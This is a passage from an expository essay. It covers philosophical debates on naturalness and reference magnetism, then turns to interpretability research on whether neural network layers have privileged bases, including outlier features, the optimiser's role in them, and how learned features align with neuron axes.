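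Weatherson answers by looking at what the listener does. O'Leary says that the beer is in the fridge, and Daniels, who wants a beer, walks to the fridge. Of the ordinary and mathematical interpretations, only the ordinary one explains the walk. The philosopher Michael Morreau objected that the walk might itself be a remark in some elaborate sign language. Weatherson replied with an example of an action that took more effort. When New York's mayor announced an evacuation before a hurricane, Weatherson's family left Lower Manhattan with an infant, and nobody would go to that trouble to make a point about mathematics.

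The reply seems successful, but it gives naturalness a smaller role. If "use" means only which sentences people accept, naturalness can't exclude the mathematical interpretation. If "use" includes what people believe, want and do, naturalness has already helped to determine those beliefs and desires, so Weatherson concludes that it has no separate role after that.

Definitions raise a more practical difficulty. Williams says he has no idea what a definition of "shoe", "string" or "sealing wax" in terms of microphysics would look like. Even if such definitions exist, they would be far too long for anyone to compare by counting connectives. In *Reference magnetism and the reduction of reference* (Williams, 2010), he suggests as a partial defence that biological terms may all need long definitions of roughly equal length, which would cancel out when we compare one biological theory with another.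 This would help if we knew that the lengths were roughly equal, but a choice between "dog" and "dog or wolf" depends on the difference in length between two definitions that nobody can write down.

### Do words need magnets?

Schwarz also rejects reference magnetism as a theory in its own right. Suppose Schwarz introduces the word "poiu" for anything that is either the number 7 or a member of the Bush administration. The members of the Bush administration form a much more natural class without the number. If naturalness can outweigh use, "poiu" might refer only to them, without any speaker knowing it. Schwarz thinks a community's words can't have secret meanings like this.

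Defenders of magnetism often cite the word "fish". People once called whales fish, and on one version of the story they were wrong even then, because the word already referred to a biological kind that excludes whales. Schwarz doubts the story, but says that speakers' intentions would explain it better than magnetism does. Speakers may have meant something like "a member of the most natural class that contains these examples". Naturalness is then part of what they intended, and the relevant kind of naturalness can be chemical, biological or social, depending on the word. For "bachelor", naturalness need not matter at all, since no hidden similarity among bachelors could show that an unmarried man isn't one.

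Schwarz adds that some indeterminacy is harmless. "It's raining" is certainly about the weather and not about numbers, but that doesn't mean every sentence has a perfectly exact meaning. Lewis left several things open, including exactly how strongly a person believes something.

Even if naturalness plays no part in reference, anyone who thinks that people can learn from experience needs some ranking of concepts. Weatherson argues that if all concepts were equally good for generalising, no evidence would ever favour one prediction about the unobserved over another, much as in the no-free-lunch theorems. But this argument doesn't show that the ranking is fundamental, the same in every possible world, or knowable without experience.

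### Can one ranking do everything?

In *Naturalness*, Dorr and Hawthorne list eleven claims that Lewis made about naturalness and ask whether any single ranking of properties could satisfy them all. The claims include that natural properties have simple definitions, make things similar, are easy to refer to, and are what every other fact depends on. Dorr and Hawthorne want believers and skeptics to argue about how much of the list some ranking satisfies, which is a more definite question than whether naturalness exists. They do not conclude that no ranking could satisfy the whole list.

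Several of the conflicts they describe between similarity and length of definition involve "or" and "not". If A has a short definition, so does "not A", but two things that aren't dogs, such as a lake and a trombone, can be arbitrarily different. Similarly, if A and B are both very natural, "A or B" still has a fairly short definition, yet an A and a B may have almost nothing in common. "Dog or wolf" is much more natural than "dog or trombone" by the standard of similarity, because dogs and wolves are alike, but the "or" adds the same length to both definitions.

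The conflict is smaller if the similarity of two things depends on all the natural properties they share and all those that separate them. "Not a dog" could then be fairly natural without making the lake and the trombone alike, because they differ in so many other ways. But any two things share infinitely many properties, so someone would have to explain how to add up the similarities and differences.

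Mass causes a different conflict. Perfect duplicates must have the same mass, which suggests that each exact mass, such as 4.183748 grams, is perfectly natural. But exact masses are very hard to refer to, since a slight change in a standard weight would change which one people were talking about. A property can therefore be fundamental and still be a poor candidate for what a word means. Objects can also be almost exactly alike even if their masses differ by a billionth of a gram.

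Dorr and Hawthorne also criticise Weatherson's argument for two rankings. They think it relies on too simple a link between naturalness and rational generalisation, and that the trouble with electrons may lie in how people think about them, not in the property. That could make a single ranking defensible, but nobody has yet worked out the link in detail.

### Williams's alternatives

Williams considers three ways to keep the balance of fit and eligibility without defining everything in terms of microphysics. One is to count properties from biology, geology and other sciences as perfectly natural. This would shorten definitions of everyday things, but artefacts and most ordinary verbs would still need to be defined. It would also change the whole picture of what is fundamental in order to solve a problem about language.

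Another is to treat "more natural than" as basic, with no definition at all. Then green is simply more natural than grue. The difficulty is that an interpretation assigns referents to many words at once, and a ranking of single properties may not give a ranking of whole interpretations. Williams imagines three interpretations, A, B and C, of a language with three predicates:

| Rank of assigned property | "Rock" | "Tree" | "Human" |
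|---|---|---|---|
| Most natural | A | B | C |
| Second | B | C | A |
| Least natural | C | A | B |

A is better than B for two of the three words, B is better than C for two, and C is better than A for two, so no interpretation beats both of the others. Adding up naturalness scores would decide between them, but only if naturalness comes in amounts that we can add, and an ordering alone does not provide those amounts.

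Williams's preferred option, which he calls parochial eligibility, drops the link with fundamental properties and measures eligibility by length of definition in some everyday language, such as English. "Dog" then has a very short definition, because English already has the word. In its crude form the proposal has obvious faults. If French speakers used "vert" for slightly bluer shades than English speakers call "green", the theory could wrongly imply that "vert" means green. It might also fail for creatures in a world whose basic features have no English names. And English contains words such as "refers", so the theory would explain reference partly in terms of reference.

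Williams therefore proposes to edit English first. An editor would remove words about meaning and words that rest on confusions, and would add words for the neighbours of any arbitrary distinction, such as a slightly bluer shade. Even then, some results would depend on the starting point. "Spork" would be a reference magnet for someone who started from the English of 2000, but not from the English of 1900. Williams accepts this, and sees no harm in having several slightly different relations that all deserve the name "reference". *No Work For a Theory of Universals* similarly offers versions of several of Lewis's theories, including his theory of reference, that avoid perfectly natural properties.

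### What a ranking needs in order to choose

A ranking can't settle the choice between "dog" and "dog or wolf" if it depends on the language used to state it. Even with a fixed list of perfectly natural properties, the ranking can still depend on which logical words are basic. If "and" and "not" are basic, "A and B" needs one connective and "not both A and B" needs two. But logicians can also build every other connective from a single one that means "not both". In that language, "not both A and B" needs one connective and "A and B" needs three, so their order is reversed. Williams regards the choice of logical vocabulary as a convention, like driving on the left, at least where it doesn't affect the truth conditions of sentences. The choice between "dog" and "dog or wolf" does affect truth conditions, because the two classify wolves differently, so it can't be treated as a convention for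 the same reason.

A ranking by naturalness also needs a rule for weighing naturalness against fit, because the more natural candidate often fits less well. For the network that gives the wrong sum for 200 of its million inputs, "it adds" is the shorter description, but the rival function fits every output by listing 200 exceptions. Suppose each error carries a fixed penalty, and each listed exception carries another. If the penalty for an error is smaller than the penalty for an exception, "it adds" wins, and it would still beat this rival if the network got half a million sums wrong. If the penalty for an error is larger, one wrong answer is enough for the rival to win. A sensible rule would have to depend on the number of errors or on whether they form a pattern. Lewis says only that fit and eligibility trade off, and Schwarz notes that Lewis gave no detailed ranking of the different constraints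 on interpreting a mind.

Finally, something must explain why thinkers, or other systems, would track the ranking. Williams asks why the ancient Romans' words should tend to refer to properties definable in terms of charge and mass, when no Roman had heard of either. One possible answer is that a theory needs no further explanation if it correctly predicts what words refer to. Sider answers that beliefs should match the world's structure as well as be true, so thinkers have a reason to use natural concepts. On Weatherson's reading of Lewis, the reason is that we interpret people as rational, and rational people generalise with "green".

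None of these answers automatically applies to a unit in a neural network, which has no beliefs for an interpreter to make reasonable. A ranking of properties by naturalness could help explain which concept the network learned if it matched the network's inductive bias. If the ranking matched only the interpreters' habits, it would explain why they chose the label "dog", but would give no reason to call the unit's response to a blurred wolf a mistake.

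## Which layers have a basis that the architecture or the training singles out?

A ranking of concepts can help us name a feature only after we have chosen a direction to name. In the layer with "dog" and "indoors", the dog detector was neuron 1 in one coordinate system and the direction (0.71, 0.71) in another. We can find out whether either system is privileged by working out which changes of coordinates each part of the network allows. If the neighbouring weights can cancel a change exactly, the network computes the same function in both systems, so the function gives us no reason to prefer either.

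### Linear stretches and the residual stream

If no activation function comes between two layers, the later weights can undo any invertible matrix M, not just a rotation, applied to the earlier layer's output, as in the example of word embeddings. M could make the "dog" vector a hundred times longer, or tilt "dog" and "indoors" from right angles to one degree apart, and the network could still compute the same function. In a linear stretch of a network, that function therefore doesn't determine the directions or lengths of the feature vectors, or the angles between them.

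Attention heads, which move information between tokens in a transformer, contain stretches like this. A head multiplies each token's vector by one matrix, takes a weighted average over the tokens, and multiplies the result by another matrix. The averaging uses the same weights for every coordinate, so we can insert M after the first matrix and M⁻¹ before the second without changing the head's output.

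The residual stream allows fewer changes, because most transformers rescale its vectors before each layer reads them. In its simplest form, the rescaling step is

RMSNorm(h) = αh / RMS(h), where RMS(h) = √((h₁² + … + h_d²)/d).

Here d is the number of coordinates and α is a single learned number. A rotation R doesn't change the length of h, so RMSNorm(Rh) = R·RMSNorm(h). So if every matrix that writes to the stream applies the rotation, every matrix that reads from it can cancel the rotation. *ARO* (2026) describes this as a coupled rotation of all the matrices that read from or write to the stream. They must all use the same R because they all contribute to one running sum.

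Stretching a single coordinate before RMSNorm changes the output, even if the stretch is undone afterwards. With α = 1, RMSNorm turns (3, 4) into (0.85, 1.13). If we first make the first coordinate ten times larger, then normalise and undo the stretch, we get (0.14, 0.19). For the vector (0, 4), the same procedure gives the same result as RMSNorm alone. The error depends on the input, so no fixed set of weights can correct it.

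Real models often have a separate learned scale for each coordinate, but this doesn't have to single out the axes. *QuaRot* (2024) multiplies the scales into the next weight matrix, after which any rotation leaves the model's output unchanged. LayerNorm, an older normalisation step, also subtracts the mean of the coordinates. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that this singles out the direction (1, 1, …, 1). But that direction is equally far from every axis, and SliceGPT can move the subtraction into neighbouring weights as well.

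### What activation functions leave

Activation functions are much more restrictive, because rotating before an activation function can give a different result from rotating after it. For example, applying ReLU to the vector (1, −1) gives (1, 0), which the example layer's 45-degree rotation turns into (0.71, 0.71). Rotating first gives (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged.

Later weights can't correct this for every input. ReLU maps both (0, −1) and (−1, 0) to (0, 0), so they become indistinguishable. If the rotation comes first, ReLU outputs (0.71, 0) for the first input and (0, 0) for the second.

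The only changes of coordinates before a ReLU that a later matrix can undo are reordering the neurons and multiplying each one by a positive number. ReLU outputs the zero vector exactly when no coordinate of its input is positive. With two neurons, these inputs fill a quarter of the plane, and the edges of that quarter are the negative halves of the axes. A change that a later matrix can undo must map this quarter onto itself, so it must also map edges onto edges. Each axis therefore ends up on an axis, possibly rescaled. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) describes the rescaling as multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and offset by a positive number a and dividing its outgoing weights by a.

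*On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (Godfrey, Brown and colleagues, 2022) works out the permitted changes for several activation functions. For the S-shaped sigmoid, the only permitted change is reordering the neurons, because doubling a sigmoid's input doesn't double its output. The paper also proves a converse for ReLU, that if the permitted changes map a finite set of directions onto itself, every direction in the set lies along an axis. Knowing the permitted changes of a ReLU layer is therefore enough to recover its neuron axes.

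One experiment compared random reordering and rescaling with random rotation in a small image classifier with an accuracy of about 87%. The researchers transformed the values just before a ReLU, froze the network up to that point, and retrained the later layers. Reordering and rescaling reduced the accuracy much less than rotation did.

| Part of the network | Changes that neighbouring weights can absorb | What the function singles out |
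|---|---|---|
| Linear stretch | Any invertible change | No directions, lengths or angles |
| Residual stream with RMSNorm | Rotations and reflections | Angles and relative lengths, but no directions |
| Layer with ReLU | Reordering and positive rescaling | The neuron axes |
| Layer with sigmoid | Reordering | The neuron axes and their scales |

A transformer can have functionally privileged axes in its MLPs and none in its residual stream, so asking whether a whole model has a privileged basis is too broad. *Privacy from Symmetry* (2026) proves that a whole transformer block can work with a rotated residual stream while the neurons inside its MLP are only reordered. This is possible because the matrix that leads into the MLP cancels the rotation before the activation function acts.

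### Extreme values in the residual stream

Tim Dettmers found that in large transformers, a few coordinates of the residual stream took values up to 20 times larger than any other. This is surprising because the residual stream's function doesn't single out any direction, and a random direction in 1,280 dimensions typically has only about 1/√1280, or 3%, of its length along any one axis. A strong feature should therefore change many coordinates slightly, not one enormously.

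In a 2023 study, Elhage and colleagues ran 128 sequences of 1,024 tokens through a language model with 200 million weights. They counted any value above 6 or below −6 as an outlier. A typical layer had 20 to 60 outlier dimensions, which are coordinates that passed this threshold at least once.

They also wanted a test that didn't depend on a threshold, and chose kurtosis, which measures how heavy the tails of a distribution are. For the coordinates hᵢ of one activation vector, with mean μ,

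kurtosis = average of (hᵢ − μ)⁴ / [average of (hᵢ − μ)²]².

Elhage and colleagues argue that if a residual stream has no privileged basis, the kurtosis of its activations, averaged over many tokens, should be close to 3, the value for a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve). In such a stream, each feature should have a random direction. One can draw a random direction by drawing every coordinate from the same Gaussian and rescaling the result to length one, because a cloud of such points looks the same from every angle. Each feature then contributes Gaussian coordinates, which stay Gaussian when a feature gets stronger or several features are added together.

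For example, suppose 1,279 coordinates come from a Gaussian with a standard deviation of one and the last coordinate is 20, which gives a kurtosis of about 74. A random rotation spreads the 20 over all the coordinates, typically changing each by about 0.6, and the kurtosis falls to about 3. In the trained model, the kurtosis was far above 3, and randomly rotating the activation vectors brought it almost exactly to 3.

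A kurtosis above 3 implies a privileged basis, but a kurtosis of 3 doesn't rule one out, since the strengths of the features might follow a Gaussian. As the example shows, a kurtosis of 3 also doesn't rule out one very strong direction that doesn't lie along an axis.

### Rotating the trained model

Elhage and colleagues then looked for the cause of the heavy tails by replacing LayerNorm with RMSNorm and a single learned scale. This removed the only operation in the forward pass that obviously depends on the axes. The new model performed as well as the old one, and its tails were, if anything, heavier.

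Another possible cause was rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so a model might do better by keeping large and small values in separate coordinates. To test this, the researchers multiplied every matrix that touched the residual stream by a random rotation or its reverse. On average, the rotations increased the test loss, but the increase was tiny compared with the loss of about 3.02 nats (a unit of prediction error) and smaller than the differences between training runs with different random starting weights.

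The axes of this residual stream are therefore privileged in the statistical sense, but the function doesn't depend on them. The rotation only turns the large components away from the axes, so it doesn't show that the model could work without those components.

Later accounts sometimes miss this distinction. *S2D* (2026), a paper about storing models at low precision, describes earlier work in which rotation made the outliers disappear without harming performance, and concludes that the outliers are not functionally necessary. Rotating the trained model supports only the narrower claim that the outliers' alignment with the axes is not necessary.

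Elhage and colleagues also trained two new models with fixed random rotations built in. One used the same rotation whenever a layer read from or wrote to the residual stream, and the other used a separate rotation for each read and write. Both performed about as well as the original model, and the kurtosis of both residual streams was almost exactly 3.

With a shared rotation, the heavy tails returned in the coordinates that the layers used for their computations, but with independent rotations, only slight tails appeared there, mostly in early layers. The outliers therefore seem to arise when many layers use the same coordinate system and reinforce one another.

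Elhage and colleagues considered the strongest remaining axis-dependent influence to be Adam, the optimiser, which turns error measurements into changes to the weights. But they said they hadn't ruled out some other mechanism.

### Why Adam depends on the coordinates

An optimiser starts from the gradient, a list of how quickly the error rises as each weight increases. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) subtracts a multiple of the gradient from the weights. Adam also divides each entry by a running estimate of its usual size, so weights with small gradients still move.

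Rotating the coordinates can change the direction in which Adam moves the weights, but not the direction in which SGD does. For example, if the gradient for two weights is (3, 4), then, ignoring the minus sign, SGD moves along (3, 4), while Adam's first step is along (1, 1) because it divides 3 by 3 and 4 by 4. If we rotate the coordinates so that the same gradient becomes (5, 0), Adam's first step is along (1, 0), which is (0.6, 0.8) in the original coordinates. That is the same direction as (3, 4), so SGD moves along it in both cases.

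One test of Adam's role is to train the same model with SGD instead. In a model with 12 million weights, excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) rose above 100 with Adam but stayed close to zero with SGD. *From Attention to Activation* (Kaul, Ma and colleagues, 2024) reports a broader comparison with models of 130 million weights. It also introduces OrthoAdam, which rotates the gradient by a fixed random matrix, applies Adam's rule, and rotates the step back.

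| Optimiser | Normalisation scale | Attention | Kurtosis | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | Shared | Modified | 140.0 | 26.6 |
| RMSProp | Shared | Modified | 70.5 | 27.4 |
| SGD with momentum | Shared | Modified | 5.0 | 25.3 |
| SGD without momentum | Shared | Modified | 3.2 | 33.4 |
| OrthoAdam | Shared | Modified | 3.0 | 26.8 |
| OrthoAdam | One per coordinate | Modified | 380.9 | 26.7 |
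| OrthoAdam | Shared | Ordinary | 323.0 | 27.3 |

Lower perplexity means better predictions. Momentum means averaging recent gradients, and RMSProp is like Adam without that averaging. The SGD models trained eight times as long as the others, so their perplexities aren't directly comparable. Ordinary attention makes a head's weights add up to one, and heads with nothing useful to add tend to put most of that weight on the first token. "Modified" attention lets a head give little weight to every token.

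The first five rows are strong evidence that Adam causes the outliers. OrthoAdam keeps Adam's adaptive steps but removes its bias toward the network's own axes, and the outliers disappear with almost no change in perplexity. The last two rows show that Adam isn't the only cause, because outliers also appear under OrthoAdam when normalisation has a separate scale for each coordinate. This is consistent with the results of Elhage and colleagues, who removed these scales but kept Adam, since either one alone seems to be enough to produce outliers.

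The effect of ordinary attention is mostly limited to the first token. In longer training runs with ordinary attention, switching from Adam to OrthoAdam reduced the kurtosis of later tokens from 141.5 to 20.2, but the first token's only from 514.9 to 446.4. It isn't obvious why the first token's large values should lie along axes, since attention weights compare tokens and don't treat any of the stream's coordinates differently from the others.

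Adam benefits from some features of the coordinate system. *Adam Exploits ℓ∞-geometry of Loss Landscape via Coordinate-wise Adaptivity* (2024) reports that a 125-million-weight GPT-2 model trained significantly worse when a random rotation mixed all of its weights together. The rotations of Elhage and colleagues affected only how layers exchanged vectors with the residual stream, and OrthoAdam uses a separate rotation for each group of weights. Adam may therefore depend on keeping groups of weights separate, but not on any particular axes in the residual stream.

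### Outliers under newer optimisers

Outliers matter to engineers because they make quantisation less accurate. Quantisation, which is often needed to keep the cost of running a model low, rounds the model's numbers to a small set of levels. If one value is very large, the levels have to be far apart, and most of the other values lose precision.

He, Noci and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training*, compared Adam with SOAP, an optimiser that computes a rotation from the gradients and applies Adam's rule in the rotated coordinates. In a 125-million-weight model, the average kurtosis, their measure of outliers, was 61.4 with Adam and 5.1 with SOAP. Their version of kurtosis has a minimum of 1, so these numbers aren't comparable with those that use a baseline of 3. *Leveraging Second-Order Curvature for Efficient Learned Image Compression*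 (2026) gives a theoretical reason for the difference by proving that, up to small terms, optimisers that scale each coordinate separately are the worst case for the growth of kurtosis.

He and colleagues also reduced outliers while keeping Adam. They removed the normalisation layers and made other changes to keep training stable. In a model with seven billion weights, the score peaked below 10, compared with more than 600 in the standard design. They attribute the outliers to the combination of normalisation and coordinate-by-coordinate adaptation, not to either one alone.

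Muon, an optimiser from 2024, treats the gradient of a weight matrix as a matrix instead of a list of separate numbers. Any matrix G can be written as UΣVᵀ, where the columns of U and V are directions and the diagonal matrix Σ contains their strengths. Muon replaces G with approximately UVᵀ, which gives all the directions equal strength. Rotating the coordinates by R changes G to RG and the step to RUVᵀ, which is the same step in the new coordinates. *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) notes that a variant of Muon was used to train Kimi K2, a model with a trillion weights, but that developers usually keep Adam for the embeddings.

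That exception turns out to matter. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*, trained versions of a 1.4-billion-weight model on 100 billion tokens:

| Training method | Excess kurtosis |
|---|---|
| Adam | 1,818.56 |
| Muon, with Adam for the embeddings | 1,575.12 |
| Muon throughout | 361.35 |
| Muon with Adam for the embeddings, a single normalisation scale and an extra matrix next to the embeddings | 0.04 |

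The extra matrix can spread any outliers in the embeddings over many coordinates. Before quantisation, the last model averaged 41.4 across ten benchmarks, against 41.5 for the Adam model, and its kurtosis stayed low in a run on a trillion tokens. Like the OrthoAdam results, the table suggests that outliers persist unless training removes several sources of axis preference at once.

Other comparisons of optimisers give less clear results. In *Beyond Outliers*, Vlassis, Ashkboos et al. (2025) trained models with six optimisers and measured the ratio of the largest value to the median value just before the final output layer. Muon had the lowest ratio, but Shampoo, which also works in rotated coordinates, had the highest. He et al. had found that a Shampoo-like method reduced outliers, though they used a different measure and examined the residual stream throughout the model. In *Beyond Outliers*,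 higher learning rates increased the ratio for every optimiser. *Advancing Model Refinement* (2026) compares Adam and Muon for fine-tuning, and the differences in activation kurtosis were small and did not consistently favour either optimiser. Changing the optimiser late in training may not affect axes that pretraining has already singled out.

### Large values that do useful work

Even if the function doesn't need the axes, the extreme values are not accidents that engineers can safely delete, according to Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026) in *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*. They found coordinates with persistently large values in the models Qwen3-235B, Qwen3-Next, GPT-OSS and DeepSeek-V3. In Qwen3-235B, coordinate 1423 was large for most tokens, whatever the text was about.

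Their explanation relies on normalisation. RMSNorm divides the whole vector by a number that depends on all its coordinates, so a very large value in one coordinate shrinks the rest. Suppose 1,279 coordinates have size 1 and the last has size 100. RMS(h) is then about 3, so normalisation shrinks the ordinary coordinates to about a third of their size. A small learned scale can then suppress the large coordinate. In one model, this scale was as low as 0.004, while most of the others were near 1.

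To test whether the rescaling is useful, Qiu and colleagues trained two-billion-weight models with a cap on the values in the residual stream. With a cap of 100 or lower, training an otherwise standard model failed. With a cap of 1,000, training succeeded, but the final loss was slightly higher. They then added a component that could scale coordinates without needing a large value. In a model that already had a similar component in its attention layers, this reduced the largest value from 2,800 to 430 and slightly improved the loss.

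These results are compatible with the rotation experiment. A component of size 100 increases the length of a vector by the same amount whether it lies along one axis or is spread across all of them, so it would rescale the other components just as much either way. The model may therefore depend on a large component somewhere, but not specifically in coordinate 1423. Separate normalisation scales could still make training more likely to put it on an axis, because a single scale can then suppress it. This might help explain why outliers return under OrthoAdam when each coordinate has its own scale, though none of these experiments tests that explanation directly.

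### Should interpretability avoid coordinates?

Some interpretability researchers have proposed that the interpretation of a network's internal states should not depend on the choice of coordinates. In the most general version of this proposal, one may apply any smooth, reversible transformation to a layer's activation vectors, even one that bends straight lines, as long as one adjusts the functions before and after the layer to match. An interpretation is then acceptable only if it stays the same under all of these transformations.

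If we can interpret only what is the same in every coordinate system, little is left to interpret. Close to a particular input, a smooth layer behaves approximately like a matrix J, whose rank is the number of independent directions that the layer passes on. New coordinates before and after the layer turn J into NJM⁻¹, where M and N can be any invertible matrices. By choosing M and N, we can turn J into any other matrix with the same dimensions and rank, so only the rank is independent of the coordinates. For example, if a layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs passes on only 22 independent directions, it does so in every coordinate system. Over larger regions, some facts about shape are also independent of the coordinates, such as whether the inputs that produce a certain output form a line or a circle.

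A change of basis does not generally preserve sparsity. If we can choose M and N freely, we can give J at most one non-zero entry in each row and column, whatever the network has learned. Finding coordinates in which a layer has few connections would therefore tell us nothing about the layer.

The usual answer is that activation functions make some coordinates matter. The output of ReLU bends sharply wherever a neuron's input crosses zero, and no smooth change of coordinates can remove these bends. They lie on surfaces, one for each neuron, and in the original coordinates each neuron's axis is the line where all the other neurons' surfaces meet. The bends therefore identify the neuron axes in any smooth coordinates, which answers the objection that rotating a ReLU layer merely replaces ReLU with a less familiar function. This argument doesn't work for smooth activation functions such as GeLU,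 whose axes stand out only if we restrict ourselves to linear changes of coordinates.

A more practical rule allows only the changes that neighbouring weights can absorb, which is close to what Yao and colleagues ask for. Under this rule, a researcher may compare the angles between directions in a residual stream with RMSNorm, but not the angles between vectors inside an attention head, where the weights can absorb a shear. A researcher may also study single neurons in an MLP, although the rule doesn't imply that meaningful features line up with them. The rule excludes a claim about coordinate 1423 of a residual stream as a claim about the model's function, but the claim can still be true of how training arranged the weights, and it is useful to an engineer who has to quantise the model.

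## Do learned features line up with neurons?

An activation function such as ReLU acts on each neuron separately, which makes it useful for features to lie along the neuron axes. Suppose a layer needs to filter out weak evidence of a dog, such as a patch of fur. If all the evidence for "dog" lies along one neuron, a negative offset before the ReLU sets weak values to zero without affecting "indoors". If the layer is rotated so that each neuron mixes the two properties, the amount of dog evidence needed to pass the cut-off would depend on whether the scene was indoors.

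This is only an incentive, and Elhage and colleagues found that features often don't line up with neurons despite it. In superposition, for example, some neurons have to respond to several features. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016) describes an early example from an image classifier. Searches for the picture that most strongly activated one hidden neuron produced a hybrid of a yellow dog and a bathtub, wherever they began. According to *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022), polysemantic neurons like this one are a main reason for treating directions, rather than neurons, as the units of a network.

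Even a polysemantic neuron may be easier to interpret than a random direction, which mixes every neuron in the layer. To find out whether features tend to line up with the neuron axes, we have to compare those axes with other directions.

### Neurons and random directions

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) compared single neurons with random directions by eye. They looked at the images that most strongly activated each neuron and the images that lay furthest along each direction, both in a network that classifies handwritten digits and in AlexNet, which classifies photographs. Both sets of images seemed equally meaningful. For example, one random direction picked out digits with a loop at the lower left. They concluded that the meaning lies in the whole space of activations and not in individual neurons.

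The few images furthest along almost any direction may have something in common, so this test could easily miss a difference. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) counted the neurons that matched labelled concepts instead of relying on visual impressions. They used images in which people had labelled objects, parts, materials, textures and colours, mostly pixel by pixel. For each neuron, they marked the places where its activation was in its top 0.5%, then divided the area shared with a labelled concept by the total area covered by either. They classed the neuron as a detector for that concept if the result was above 0.04.

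They applied this to 256 neurons in the last convolutional layer of a version of AlexNet that recognises scenes. Randomly rotating the layer's activations, which loses no information, cut the number of different concepts with a detector by 80%. This is good evidence that neurons line up with concepts better than random directions do. However, the threshold of 0.04 is low, and the method can only find concepts that someone has labelled. A random rotation is also a weak comparison, because some other set of directions might do better than the neurons.

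### Matching neurons across networks

Another test doesn't require any labels. If training tends to put the same features on single neurons, two separately trained networks should have neurons that respond alike, though perhaps in a different order. Khosla and Williams (2023), in *Soft Matching Distance*, developed a score for this:

s = max over P of Σ Pᵢⱼ rᵢⱼ

Here rᵢⱼ is the correlation between neuron i in one network and neuron j in the other, over the same inputs, and Pᵢⱼ is the weight given to that pair. If the networks have the same number of neurons, the score is the average correlation under the best one-to-one pairing. If they don't, a neuron's weight can be divided among several partners, but each neuron must have the same total weight as the others in its network. Without this rule, a very wide layer would seem similar to almost anything, because every neuron in the other network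 could be paired with a highly correlated one in that layer.

Two copies of the "dog" and "indoors" layer would score 1, even if one copy had its neurons in the opposite order. Rotating one copy by 45 degrees would reduce the score to 0.71 over the four example photographs. Measures that ignore rotation would not change.

Khosla and Williams gradually rotated one image classifier's activations and compared them with another's. For networks that differed only in their random starting weights, the similarity score fell steadily as the rotation increased, in both early and late layers. The same happened for networks with different architectures or training images. The neuron axes therefore agree across networks more than they would by chance. Even so, Khosla and Williams note that most hidden neurons have no meaning that people can recognise.

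Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023), in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, also looked for the best one-to-one pairing, but they used pairs of untrained networks as the baseline and got a less encouraging result. At all but the narrowest widths, pairs of trained networks matched less well than pairs of untrained ones. Making the networks up to 32 times wider barely changed how well the trained ones matched.

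But the neuron axes mattered within each network. In a rotate-and-retrain test like the one in the previous section, Brown and colleagues found that rotating layers reduced accuracy about as much as giving those layers random weights.

These findings are compatible with those of Khosla and Williams, because two trained networks can match better along their own axes than along rotated ones and still match poorly overall. Untrained networks can match well because a wide enough collection of random neurons will contain a near-copy of almost any other random neuron. Training seems to find one of many workable sets of neurons. When Brown and colleagues gave two networks the same first two blocks of layers and froze them, the later neurons matched much better, so which set training finds may depend partly on what the early layers compute.

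### Neuron axes in the residual stream

No activation function acts on the residual stream, so there is less reason to expect its coordinates to carry features. In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) tested whether they do. They recorded the activations of 12 language models on 627 sentences and matched each coordinate in one model with the most correlated coordinate in another. They chose the matches using some of the sentences and measured the correlations on the rest.

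The average correlation was 0.27 with the models' own axes and 0.25 after a random rotation. The difference is tiny, but the models' own axes scored higher in all 12 comparisons. The best rotation the researchers found did far better than the original axes.

De Varda and colleagues repeated the test with properties of language in place of a second model, such as whether a sentence is grammatical and how pleasant a word's meaning is. On average, single coordinates correlated better with these properties than rotated ones did, by 0.02 to 0.05 depending on the property. The best rotation again did much better. So features align slightly with the axes of the residual stream, but most of the structure lies along other directions. They report from earlier work that in vision and hearing networks, the original axes come much closer to matching the best rotation.

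Most of this preference developed during training. In pairs of models with different random seeds, the advantage of the original axes grew from about 0.003 at the start (not clearly different from zero) to 0.014 at the end. One possible cause is Adam, which also seems to produce the stream's extreme values. Another is that a coordinate might receive most of its input from a few MLP neurons and respond to similar things as they do.

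### Moving the axes

The studies so far compare axes in finished networks, so they can't establish what made features favour one set of axes. Bird (2025), in *The Spotlight Resonance Method*, tested the activation function directly by changing the axes on which it acts. The function tanh squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1, and networks normally apply it to each coordinate. Bird instead used

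f(h) = tanh(h·b₁)b₁ + tanh(h·b₂)b₂ + … + tanh(h·bₘ)bₘ

where the bᵢ are directions of length one that Bird chose. If they are the neuron axes, this is ordinary tanh.

Bird trained small autoencoders, networks that reproduce an image after passing it through a narrow middle layer. To avoid other influences, Bird left out normalisation and trained with gradient descent with momentum instead of Adam. Bird then rotated a "spotlight", a cone reaching about 26 degrees to each side of its centre, through the plane containing two chosen directions, and counted how many activation vectors fell inside it.

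In a trained network with 24 neurons and 48 chosen directions, the spotlight contained more vectors whenever it passed a chosen direction. In some planes, the peak included about 90% of the test images. Before training, the spotlight contained very few vectors in any direction. In another network, Bird repeated the search around the ordinary neuron axes and around random directions, and found no comparable pattern. No activation function had yet acted on these vectors, so the learned weights must have produced the clusters.

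In a second study, Bird (2025), in *Emergence of Quantised Representations Isolated to Anisotropic Functions*, compared ordinary tanh with a version that treats all directions alike:

f(h) = tanh(‖h‖) h/‖h‖

Ordinary tanh and the symmetric version are identical along the neuron axes and differ elsewhere. Activation vectors tended to form separate clusters with ordinary tanh but stayed more evenly spread with the symmetric version. Together, the two studies are strong evidence that the activation function can cause alignment, at least in small autoencoders. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) instead attributes privileged axes to the constraints of the task. Both explanations could be right, since the activation function might determine which axes are available and the task might determine which features align with them.

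Activation vectors can cluster around an axis that has no clear meaning. In a network trained on small photographs, Bird found one axis that separated ships and aeroplanes from frogs and horses, perhaps because it distinguished sky and water from woodland. But Bird picked this example by hand, and some other axes showed no such differences between categories.

### Small circuits made of neurons

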